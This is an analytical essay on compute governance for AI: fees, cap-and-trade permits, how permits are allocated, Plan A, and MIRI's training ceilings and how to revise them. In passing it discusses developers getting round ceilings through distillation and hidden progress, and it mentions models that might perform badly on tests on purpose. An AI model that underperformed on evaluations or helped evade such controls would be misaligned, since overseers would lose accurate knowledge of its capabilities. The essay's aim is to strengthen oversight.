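The rate γ depends on the type of data. A developer that continues training an existing model pays the difference between the fee for the final model and the fee for the starting model, so it can't reduce the total fee by training in small steps.

The proposal sets the rate for text by assuming a tax of $1 billion on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of data, its figures for ChatGPT. Without the exemption, the tax on a small model that detects skin cancer would be 73 cents. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so taxing that product is close to taxing compute, but data is harder to define. The 45 terabytes were mostly raw web text, which OpenAI filtered down to about 570 gigabytes before training GPT-3. Counting only the filtered text would cut the tax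 from $1 billion to about $13 million. A data tax would also miss much of the compute that developers now use for reinforcement learning.

The proposal recommends a constant rate over an exponentially rising one because nobody knows how large a dangerous model has to be. If researchers found a way to build AGI with half as many parameters, a $1 trillion tax at a constant rate would fall to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but an exponential tax could fall by a factor of a million. Any steeply rising compute charge has the same weakness.

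One reader who commented on the proposal objected that carbon taxes work because a thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, whereas the first company to train a more capable model adds far more risk than those that follow. This reader suggested taxing only models with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one, but thought it more practical to make the few leading companies ask an international body for permission. Other critics expected developers to move to permissive countries, or to train parts of a model separately and combine them. A more sympathetic reader replied that compute should be easier to police than carbon because data centres are concentrated.

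The point about the first company seems right for a fee aimed at catastrophic risk, and it supports having a ceiling. But it understates the risk from later companies, which may be less careful or may release models that anyone can misuse.

### Taxes on compute, tokens and electricity

Most recent proposals aim to replace wage tax revenue, which may shrink if AI takes over more work. The most detailed analysis is *Public finance in the age of AI*, a Brookings working paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026). Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no say in the analysis.

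They treat computing hardware as capital, like a factory. Taxing it discourages investment and raises the price of everything businesses produce with AI, so they consider the tax a second choice while people remain the main consumers. They would exempt AI development and leave compute taxes mainly for a later stage, in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest most of what they earn. In their simplest model of that stage, the best tax rate depends only on how much people value the future compared with the present. The rate is 4% with a standard yearly discount factor of 0.96, and about 11% under other assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption. These rates apply to the value of the AI systems' capital and output, and they don't translate into a price per FLOP.

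For now, Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on tokens that consumers buy. Governments could collect it through value-added tax and exempt business use. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a company that used the same model to write software would not.

This is a serious argument against using a permit scheme mainly to raise revenue, but a much weaker one against a fee meant to reduce harm, because such a fee is supposed to discourage some investment. The paper itself mentions that taxes on compute or tokens could steer companies towards technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, at least until labour has lost most of its value.

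Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, are more favourable to taxing capital. They argue that once AI can do every essential task, hardware such as chips and robots will be the scarcest input and will receive most of the economy's income. In their view, the most reliable way to reduce inequality would then be to tax that income and pay the revenue out to everyone, or to give everyone a share of the capital. Both papers favour taxing AI capital in a more automated economy than today's, so they disagree less than it seems.

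Opponents have concentrated on proposals closer to enactment. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* accepts that AI may one day require tax changes but regards the predictions behind a compute tax as overconfident. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a tax on tokens. According to The AI Daily Brief, David Friedman replied that a million tokens could be spam or valuable legal advice, and that providers divide the same text into tokens differently. Text in Mandarin can take two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages ten to fifteen times as many. A charge per FLOP would have part of the same problem, because a model does more computing to process more tokens.

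Regulators could instead tax electricity, which would be easier to measure than compute. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, cite a proposal to charge data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s uses about 9 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, so the tax would be about $470,000, roughly half the illustrative compute fee. Bornstein and Bedi object that this tax would penalise data centres with clean power and encourage companies to move.

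### Paying with tests, chips or a deposit

Holders could contribute something other than money for some increments. US officials have experimented with investment conditions on chip exports. Under a permit scheme, a developer that owed $9 million could instead fund $9 million of safety testing or give universities 4.5 million H100-hours, enough for about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The donated chip time would improve access more than the baseline does, provided universities could use it when they needed it, not only when the developer's chips were idle.

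Testing is harder to credit, because a developer might claim credit for tests it would have run anyway, or choose testers who are unlikely to find anything. The regulator would do better to collect the money and hire the testers itself. Every permit should require the developer to admit inspectors, with no discount for agreeing and no option to pay extra to keep them out.

Bornstein and Bedi also suggest a deposit that the government returns with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set period. This rewards good results, which an ordinary fee does not. But the developer would lose at most its deposit, however many people the model harmed, and would have a new reason to hide an incident until the refund arrived.

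### Selling permission to take risks

Some people will object to the fee on principle, because it lets a company buy the right to risk other people's lives. The people put at risk have not agreed to it, and the money goes to the government. A fee might also make developers less cautious, by turning a question of conscience into an ordinary expense. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late.

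Supporters of the scheme can reply that the ceiling and the safety conditions limit what the government sells. Even below the ceiling, a developer must pass the same tests as everyone else before it can buy an increment. It pays for using a large amount of compute, just as an airline pays landing fees but must still keep its aircraft airworthy.

I find this convincing only if the tests are good. A run below the ceiling may still be unsafe, and safety then depends mostly on the permit's safety conditions. Risk weights need particular care because they let a less careful developer pay more and carry on. The law should set a minimum safety standard that developers cannot pay to avoid, and use the weights only to reward those who exceed it.

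## Allocating and trading a limited supply

A fee lets total compute grow as long as developers keep paying. A government that wants to limit the total has to issue a fixed number of permits and decide who gets them.

The hard ceiling limits the compute used to train each model, but not the total used by all developers. Suppose the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP per model, and twelve developers each train a model with 9 × 10^26. All of them are below the ceiling, but together they use about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. If the government also caps the total at 5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, the twelve have to share less than half of what they wanted. With only the cap, one developer could buy permits for 2 × 10^27 FLOP and use them all on a single model. A government that wants both to slow progress and to prevent the most dangerous runs needs both limits.

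A total cap needs a rule for sharing permits, because every permit that one developer uses is unavailable to the others. A ceiling needs no such rule, because one developer's run doesn't change anyone else's limit.

Some pollution credit programmes look like a cap on total emissions but don't limit the total. Companies that stay below a baseline earn credits, which they can sell to companies above it. Each new company below the baseline adds credits, so total emissions can keep rising. A compute law would have the same flaw if permit holders could sell their unused free baseline. A thousand companies with no computers and a baseline of 10^25 FLOP each could sell 10^28 FLOP to the largest developers. The free baseline therefore should not be tradable.

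### Four ways to share out permits

Suppose a government issues 100 permits, each allowing 10^25 FLOP above the baseline in a given year. Last year company A used 100 permits' worth of compute and company B used 50, but B's models are more efficient and served as many tokens as A's. Company C is new.

In an auction of 100 permits, A bids for 60 at $3 million each, B for 30 at $2 million and C for 20 at $1.2 million. The regulator fills the highest bids first, so A and B get all the permits they bid for and C gets the remaining ten. All three pay the lowest successful bid, $1.2 million per permit.

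| Method | A | B | C | Who receives the permits' value, $120 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 67 | 33 | 0 | A and B |
| Efficiency benchmark | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Auction | 60 | 30 | 10 | The government |
| Lottery with equal odds | 33 on average | 33 on average | 33 on average | The winners |

If trading works smoothly, the first allocation affects who gets the money more than who uses the compute. Under the past-use rule, A would sell seven permits to C and B would sell three to C, so each company would end up with the same number of permits as in the auction.

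Allocating permits by past use is the easiest method to get through a legislature, because existing companies lose the least. But if companies know in advance which year will count, they will run their chips as hard as they can that year, so the law should use a year that is already over.

A regulator can reward efficient companies by using a benchmark, which sets each company's permits by multiplying its output by the compute an efficient company needs per unit of output. Tokens are a poor unit of output, since a company could earn more permits by making its answers longer. Training is even harder to benchmark, because a benchmark for compute per unit of capability would reward developers for improving their algorithms, which a government trying to slow AI progress should not encourage.

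An auction raises money and needs no estimate of anyone's output, but a large bidder can manipulate it. If A asks for only 49 permits, total demand falls to 99, and without a minimum price the permits become free. A gives up 11 permits but pays nothing for the other 49, for a net gain of $39 million. A minimum price of $1 million per permit would make this unprofitable.

A lottery gives C the same chance as A. But a developer who needs 60 permits for a run can't do much with 33. If winners can resell, they collect money that the government could have raised. Companies would also have a reason to set up affiliates to enter more often. A lottery makes more sense for sharing a small reserve of chip time among universities, with no resale.

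### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi proposed a cap-and-trade system for AI in January 2026 and revised it in May. They want to reduce emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. Each year a governing body would give a free allowance of power for running models to every company above a set level of compute. Companies could sell what they didn't use or save it for later years, and would face harsh penalties for using too much.

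The system covers inference but not training. Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI development would be unrealistic and would damage leading research. They also point to evidence that inference accounts for a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. Excluding training is defensible if the goal is to save energy, but it is a bad choice for preventing a catastrophe or slowing progress, because a company short of allowances could move its chips from serving customers to training its next model. The regulator would also have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts as training or inference.

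They would give the allowances away because they expect developers to relocate if they have to buy them, a problem they call "AI leakage". The formula is

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the company's recent inference, measured in FLOP. The benchmark is the energy an efficient company needs per FLOP. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator could raise it for companies that use clean power and lower it for those that use fossil fuels, broke last year's limit or behaved like monopolists.

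Suppose two companies each perform 10^26 FLOP of inference a year, and each receives the benchmark for that amount, 80 million kilowatt-hours. The first uses H100s and needs about 90 million, so it has to buy 10 million. The second has newer chips and needs only 64 million. It can sell 16 million or perform 25% more inference.

### Would companies use less compute?

Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would use less compute under their system. A company chooses x, its annual inference compute, to maximise

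−x^(−k) − ax.

The first term is the model's loss, which shrinks as the company uses more compute, and k sets how quickly. The cost of each unit is a. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price b per unit, it becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a price of 0.01 reduces the company's use from 10 units to about 7.1. The price matters even to a company with free allowances, because using one means giving up the chance to sell it.

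A higher price never makes a company want more compute, whatever the company gains from using it, so this result doesn't depend on the particular loss curve. But the proof takes the price as given, and in a real market the price depends on how many allowances the regulator issues. If a hundred identical companies receive 10 units each, they will all want to sell 2.9. With no buyers, the price falls to zero and everyone goes back to using 10. Compute falls only if the regulator issues fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use.

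The simulations also show that a company with a large enough allowance can be better off than with no system. In this model, some companies can benefit this way but not all at once, because sellers gain only what buyers pay and each company has moved away from the amount of compute that suited it best.

The allocation formula weakens the result more, because the proof treats a company's allowance as fixed while the formula ties it to recent use. Bornstein and Bedi cite the EU carbon market's two-year rolling average as an example. Under that average, an extra unit of compute this year raises the company's output figure by half a unit in each of the next two years. A company exactly at the benchmark would eventually get back every allowance it used, and a more efficient one would get back more, so either would have little reason to cut its use. The EU adjusts allocations only when the average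 moves by more than 15%, but AI developers whose compute grows several-fold a year would easily pass that threshold.

The formula doesn't fix the total either. If every company's output quadruples, the benchmark has to fall by three-quarters to keep the allowances from growing. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total compute to fall with it. But if a company's own energy use per FLOP falls just as fast, its smaller allowance still covers the same number of operations.

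A regulator could fix the scheme by setting the total first, using a base year that is already over, and scaling all the allowances to fit. It would also need to reserve some allowances for newcomers. A start-up below the threshold receives none, and one that has just crossed it has little past output, so without a reserve the companies that Bornstein and Bedi most want to help would have few or no allowances to sell.

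### Permits for chips and robots in Plan A

*AI 2040*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a much larger permit market. In its scenario, governments follow its recommendation, Plan A. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* doesn't predict that governments will do this, but it presents the later effects as predictions.

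*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a plan in which participating countries confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and let their total production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the US cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. Governments auction the permits, and companies can trade them.

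These limits are very high by present standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the 2032 cap would let the United States alone have 250 times as much. Newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so a fourfold limit would not have slowed it. The limit constrains growth in the scenario because AI and robots build factories far faster than people can. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, give the limit as one doubling a year, which would be much stricter, multiplying production by 32 over five years instead of about 1,000.

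A cap on data-centre chips would also tempt developers to use consumer ones. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, the plan described in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* might extend cap-and-trade to those chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they can't train AI.

### Objections to Plan A's limits

Critics disagree about whether the limits are too tight or too loose. One sympathetic reviewer expects the robot cap to slow economic growth significantly, thinks a permit would cost more than $200,000, and would leave robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that the economy would grow by 50% in 2032, as the plan projects, or that permit sales could pay for a larger welfare state, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Krier also thinks central control over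 compute and research would leave too little room for experiment. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says this "seriously mischaracterizes" the proposal.

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought worries that Plan A allows too much hardware. If governments hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing, and the agreement then collapses, AI systems could use all that compute to improve one another very quickly. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the speed-up at 25 times if the collapse comes in 2033 and about 600 times if it comes in 2040. A reader objected that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. That is a good reason to doubt the 600-times figure, but more compute would still make a collapse more dangerous. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, by contrast, approvingly called Plan A the most accelerationist plan anyone has set out in detail.

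Dividing the quotas between countries may be harder than agreeing on the total. The same sympathetic reviewer sees no obvious compromise between China and the United States. Quotas based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to quotas based on the robots each country already has. The two countries would probably swap positions on chips, since the United States has more of them and China has about four times as many people.

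*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no proper procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, countries ban a training practice once a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, generally agree that it is unsafe. This loose arrangement might work for obviously dangerous practices, where countries' interests overlap. But when total compute is fixed, a larger quota for one country means a smaller one for another, so countries would need a formula or an arbitrator.

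### What to do with the auction money

Under Plan A, most of the permit revenue would go to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* puts the dividend at $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. The US government would also pay an average of $1,200 a year each to about 4 billion adults in other countries, excluding China, which would have its own AI boom.

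On the 2032 figures, selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $16 trillion, enough to cover the $12 trillion cost of paying $45,000 to each of about 270 million American adults. But companies will pay that much only if each robot earns it back. The $120 million from the auction of 100 compute permits would give each American adult 44 cents. Until AI earns far more than it does now, inspectors and chip time for universities are better uses of the money.

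A dividend gives voters a reason to defend the permit system, but it may also lead them to favor a looser cap. If the government could sell 200 permits at $800,000 each instead of 100 at $1.2 million, its revenue would rise from $120 million to $160 million, and each person's dividend would grow. An independent body should therefore set the number of permits without regard to revenue.

The government could also use the money to buy shares in AI companies, for a public fund or for citizens directly. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that either would give people more control than cash payments would, because shareholders have some say in what companies do with their assets. But a government with a large stake in the companies would profit from issuing them more permits.

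### Saving and hoarding permits

Bornstein and Bedi let companies save allowances, as carbon markets do. This is reasonable for energy, since a kilowatt-hour saved this year can cover one used next year, but much riskier when the aim is to limit what AI can do. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a permit saved for two years will yield as much capability as 36 permits would have when the government issued it. Companies could also save permits for several years and then use them all at once, far exceeding the annual total.

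To cancel that gain, a saved permit would have to lose five-sixths of its value each year, so it is simpler to let permits expire after twelve months. If they all expired on 31 December, companies would rush to use their remaining permits in the autumn. The regulator can avoid this by issuing a quarter of the permits every three months. It should not let companies borrow from future years, because a company that has already trained its model has little reason to repay and may go bankrupt before it does.

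Even if permits expire, a company could buy them to keep them from a rival. Suppose A would lose $150 million in profit if C trained a competing model with ten permits. A can stop C by buying those permits for about $12 million. If the law confiscates idle permits and bars their owner from the next auction, A also has to use the permits, which costs another $140 million in chip rental. Hoarding then costs about $152 million, slightly more than the profit it protects, unless A has something useful to do with the compute.

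### How much one company may hold

In 1984 the economist Robert Hahn showed that a permit market can fail when one company is large enough to move the price. Such a company buys too few permits in order to keep the price low, or sells too few in order to keep it high. The initial allocation then affects who uses the compute. Limiting each company's share of the permits would reduce this power.

Whether any AI company would hold a large share of the permits depends on which users need them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. OpenAI accounted for 10–15% of the world's working AI compute, and the three companies together for 20–30%. If every AI user needed permits, a limit of 20% per company would not have affected any of the three. If only these three and the laboratories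 at Google and Meta needed permits, OpenAI would have held between a quarter and a third of them. That range relies on Epoch AI's rough guess that the Google and Meta laboratories use half of their parent companies' chips. Under a scheme with a free baseline, OpenAI's share would fall between its shares in these two cases.

The shares could also change quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year have about 80% after five years. A government should therefore set the limit before any company reaches it. Otherwise, it would have to order a company to switch off working chips or hand them to someone else, which the company would fight hard to prevent.

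As with the yearly totals, rented chips should count towards the customer's share. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, which also serves outside customers. If those customers' use counted towards Google's share, Google might have to turn them away, including some of its competitors. Cloud companies can still favour their own laboratories when chips are scarce, so the regulator should watch for refusals to rent.

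Rivals rent computing capacity to each other when the price is high enough. In 2026 xAI agreed to let Anthropic use a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal is some evidence that companies will sell capacity they don't need, although Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying well above the usual rate.

### Do permits protect the largest companies?

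The obvious objection to a total cap is that it protects the companies that are already on top. Their past use earns them free permits, and they have the money to outbid others and the lawyers to deal with the regulator. The cap may also stop a newcomer from buying as much compute as those companies relied on to get ahead.

In an auction, companies pay for permits instead of receiving them for free. At $1.2 million for 10^25 FLOP, a permit adds less than 9% to the roughly $14 million cost of renting the chips, so a start-up that can pay for the chips can usually pay for the permit too. But a cap tight enough to slow AI progress would push the permit price much higher. If a permit cost as much as renting the chips, the start-up would have to raise twice as much money, while a large company could pay from its profits.

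A set-aside helps more in that case. The regulator could reserve ten of the 100 permits for companies that have bought none in the past three years, and sell them at the minimum price. Ten permits are enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP or ten smaller ones. Buyers must not be allowed to resell the reserved permits, and the permits should lapse if a larger company buys a start-up that holds them. Otherwise many would soon end up with A.

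Expiry means early winners can't profit from their permits indefinitely. But it also makes data centres harder to finance, because lenders want to know that the owner can use the chips for years. To reassure lenders, the regulator could sell some permits several years ahead, each valid for one named year, and count them all towards the limit on a company's share.

These measures answer most of the objection to annual auctions, but the only remedy for permanent free permits based on past use is to abandon them. Even with these measures, the largest companies would keep the models they trained before the cap. Better algorithms would eventually let newcomers match those models within the free baseline, but matching this year's best model would still take permits. Plan A deals with this by making all AI research public, which helps other companies catch up but removes much of the reward for inventing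 something first.

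## Setting and revising the hard ceiling

Better algorithms help newcomers catch up, but they also weaken a hard ceiling. A regulator therefore has to decide both where to set the ceiling and how to revise it. Published proposals give definite numbers for the ceiling but much less detail on how it should change.

### Published ceilings

The lowest published ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

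The 10^27 ceilings mentioned earlier come from *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years, and from *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre.

*How to Catch a GPU* also attributes a ban above 10^25 FLOP to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). But that paper leaves the level of the ceiling open, and mentions 10^25 only as an example, from other proposals, of a level that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the later one may record the ceiling the first group had in mind.

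| Proposal | Supervised tier | Forbidden above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models | Monitoring of any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Left open | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence from 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
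| *Keep the Future Human* | Reports from 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Reports from 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU*, which also describes Aguirre's middle tier as licensing. In the main text of his essay, however, developers at that level only have to report their compute, and whether they need a licence depends on what their systems can do. His speed limit applies to models in operation. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a single system could use about 100,000 H100s.

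The three proposals with definite ceilings all have a free tier, a supervised tier and a forbidden tier, but none of them sets a price. Under MIRI's treaty, developers in the supervised tier must show inspectors all their training code and data instead of paying. They can use only techniques on an approved list, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing.

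A government could add a charge, but a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would leave very little compute to charge for. At the illustrative rate of $100,000 per 10^24 FLOP, the developer of the largest lawful run would owe about $99,000 if the free baseline ended at 10^22. With a baseline of 10^25 and a ceiling of 10^27, the developer would owe $99 million.

### How MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice. It says that limiting capabilities directly would be better, but that developers can measure them only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model. The aim was to set the highest ceiling that would not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, and the paper admits that nobody knows where that is.

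Forecasting methods don't settle where to set the ceiling. Researchers can use small training runs to estimate how well a larger model will predict text, but they would still have to work out which dangerous abilities come with a given score. The estimate also holds only if algorithms and data stay the same, and in late 2025 both were improving quickly.

MIRI therefore chose the ceiling out of caution. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compared the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argued that the right response was to brake. It set the ceiling somewhat below the compute used to train two models near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B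 (about 5 × 10^24). A training run at the ceiling would have cost around $1 million.

MIRI calls the result a gamble. It is betting that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the treaty takes effect. It is also betting that later secret research would not make 10^22 FLOP enough, a risk that remains because inspectors would not check the methods used in smaller runs.

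These arguments support a ceiling below the frontier of late 2025, but they would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well as 10^24. The margin has also shrunk since then. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, a 10^24 run in late 2026 achieves what took 6 × 10^24 a year earlier, more than either of those two models used. MIRI expected the treaty to take one to two years to come into force, so it knew some of the margin would disappear.

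One reader of MIRI's post pointed out that 10^24 is far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law, and suspected that those thresholds were based more on political feasibility than on safety analysis. Another thought a ceiling should depend first on what governments can enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, one H100 could supply it in about 27 hours, and no inspectorate could prevent that. This is a good reason to have other defences, but an easily enforced ceiling would not help much either if it were too high to prevent the danger.

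### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

Aguirre deliberately set his limit above the compute used by any model that then existed. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half his limit. He uses the ceiling as a last defence against runaway superintelligence. He also opposes artificial general intelligence, but he thinks a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent it, so for that he relies mainly on strict legal liability and licensing. MIRI has no comparable system of liability and safety licences, so it relies mainly on its ceiling and a ban on research.

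A permit scheme can therefore justify a higher ceiling if it requires demanding safety tests below it, while poor tests make the case for a low ceiling much stronger. Setting the ceiling too high is also a worse mistake than setting it too low, because a regulator can raise a low ceiling but can't recover every copy of a dangerous model or make developers forget how to build it. Scher and colleagues add that once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

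A regulator could base the ceiling on the most capable model that independent testers have examined thoroughly and found acceptable, instead of guessing where danger begins. Suppose that model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the next review is a year away. If efficiency rises sixfold in that time, the ceiling must be 5 × 10^25 all year to keep new models from surpassing the tested one. With a review every three months, efficiency would rise only about 1.6-fold between reviews, so the ceiling could start at 1.9 × 10^26, nearly four times as high, with the same protection.

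### Is 16 H100s too few?

MIRI's treaty would require governments to move any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

One critic thought this ceiling much too strict. At half speed, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest existing runs, none of which had caused a catastrophe. The critic arrived at a ceiling of 64 H100s, which would let an unmonitored site do the equivalent of such a run in about 50 years if algorithms improved tenfold.

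MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from the target. Its ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, 500 times lower, and training with 8-bit numbers halves the time. On those assumptions, 16 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in two years and 64 reach it in six months. Another reader objected that the tenfold allowance is far too small for 50 years. If algorithms improve threefold each year, they get ten times better in about two years.

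The reply is convincing if the ceiling has to be 10^24. With a ceiling of 10^27 and the same two-year standard, an unmonitored site could hold 16,000 H100s. A legislature should therefore choose the ceiling first and derive the site limit from it. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters as small as its site limit.

### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year. To keep the permitted capability constant, a ceiling that starts at C must after t years be

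C / g^t.

It reaches the free baseline, B, after

t = log(C/B) / log g years.

Ho and colleagues' December 2025 estimate gives g = 6. With a ceiling of 10^27 and a baseline of 10^25, t is log 100 / log 6, or about 2.6 years. At that point the ceiling equals the baseline, so no single training run can fall in the paid tier. Companies would still pay for inference and for many smaller runs that together exceed the baseline.

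If the regulator leaves the ceiling at 10^27, after 2.6 years any developer can reach the capability the ceiling was meant to forbid within its free allowance. A limit on perplexity would avoid this problem.

The value of g is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use 3, from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, though MIRI noted that newer data pointed to a much faster rate. *Keep the Future Human* cites 2.5 for image recognition. A rate above 6 is possible now that AI does a growing share of AI research, so the table includes 10.

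| Yearly factor, g | Ceiling after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5.0 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.0 years |

Even at the slowest rate, the paid tier lasts only five years. Starting with a ceiling ten times higher would add just 1.3 years at g = 6 and would permit much more dangerous models in the meantime.

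Averages also don't show sudden jumps. The same 2024 paper estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. If an equally large improvement arrived the week after an annual review, a ceiling of 10^27 would be 7.2 times too high for almost a year. Also, g measures progress on general tests, and the compute needed for one dangerous skill, such as designing a virus, could fall faster or slower.

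MIRI would try to reduce g itself by banning research that makes general AI more capable. If the ban brought g down to 1.5, a 10^27 ceiling would take more than 11 years to fall to 10^25. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because otherwise ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. A tiered permit without such a ban would gain a few years, which may be worthwhile, but a legislature should not present it as a permanent limit.

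### Distillation

Developers can also get around a ceiling through distillation, by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and took 10^27 FLOP to train. It generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter student on them.

| What the regulator counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
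| That, and the teacher's work writing the text | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| That, and the teacher's own training | just over 10^27 FLOP |

MIRI's draft treaty defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters. That suggests the first count, which would put the student well below the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty also lets people keep using older models trained with more compute than that, so there would be plenty of strong teachers. Its limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models would not stop a developer from using their outputs to train a new model. Inspectors would at least see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

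The third count follows the rule that a ceiling should cover a model's whole lineage, but in this example it would ban the student for exceeding 10^27 even if the student were much weaker than its lawful teacher. The regulator could exempt students that prove no more capable than their teachers in independent tests. The teacher's safety requirements should still apply to these students, since they are cheaper to run and easier to copy.

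Distillation also limits what a falling ceiling can do. If the ceiling drops from 10^27 to 2.8 × 10^25 over two years, the models from the first year still exist, and developers can keep training new models on their outputs. To slow this, the regulator could require companies that sell access to their strongest models to watch for customers collecting outputs in bulk. That would not work for models whose weights are public.

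Some of the measured gain in efficiency probably comes from distillation, because a student model looks very efficient if researchers count only its own training compute. A ceiling that prevented developers from training stronger teacher models might therefore lower g somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Four revision rules

A fixed schedule is the simplest way to lower the ceiling. The law could divide it by three every year, and developers and their lenders could plan around it. But if efficiency rose sixfold a year, the ceiling would be four times too high after two years and 16 times too high after four. If the law divided by six and efficiency rose only threefold, the ceiling would be too low by the same factors, and developers would lose useful models for no gain in safety.

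Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest indexing the ceiling to evidence of efficiency gains, lowering it whenever a broad set of capability tests shows that a model matches an earlier level of performance with less compute. For example, if a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP matched last year's best model at 10^27, the ceiling would fall to 2 × 10^26. They don't trust such tests to show whether a model is safe, because tests can miss unknown dangers, but they think a regulator can use them to track efficiency if it adds a substantial safety margin.

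Developers would have a reason to hide their progress, because a company that published an efficient method would lower the ceiling for itself and everyone else. An index based on public models would therefore lag behind the companies' private ones, perhaps by a year or more. The regulator would need to see internal training records and to test unreleased models itself, so that developers could not make them perform badly on purpose.

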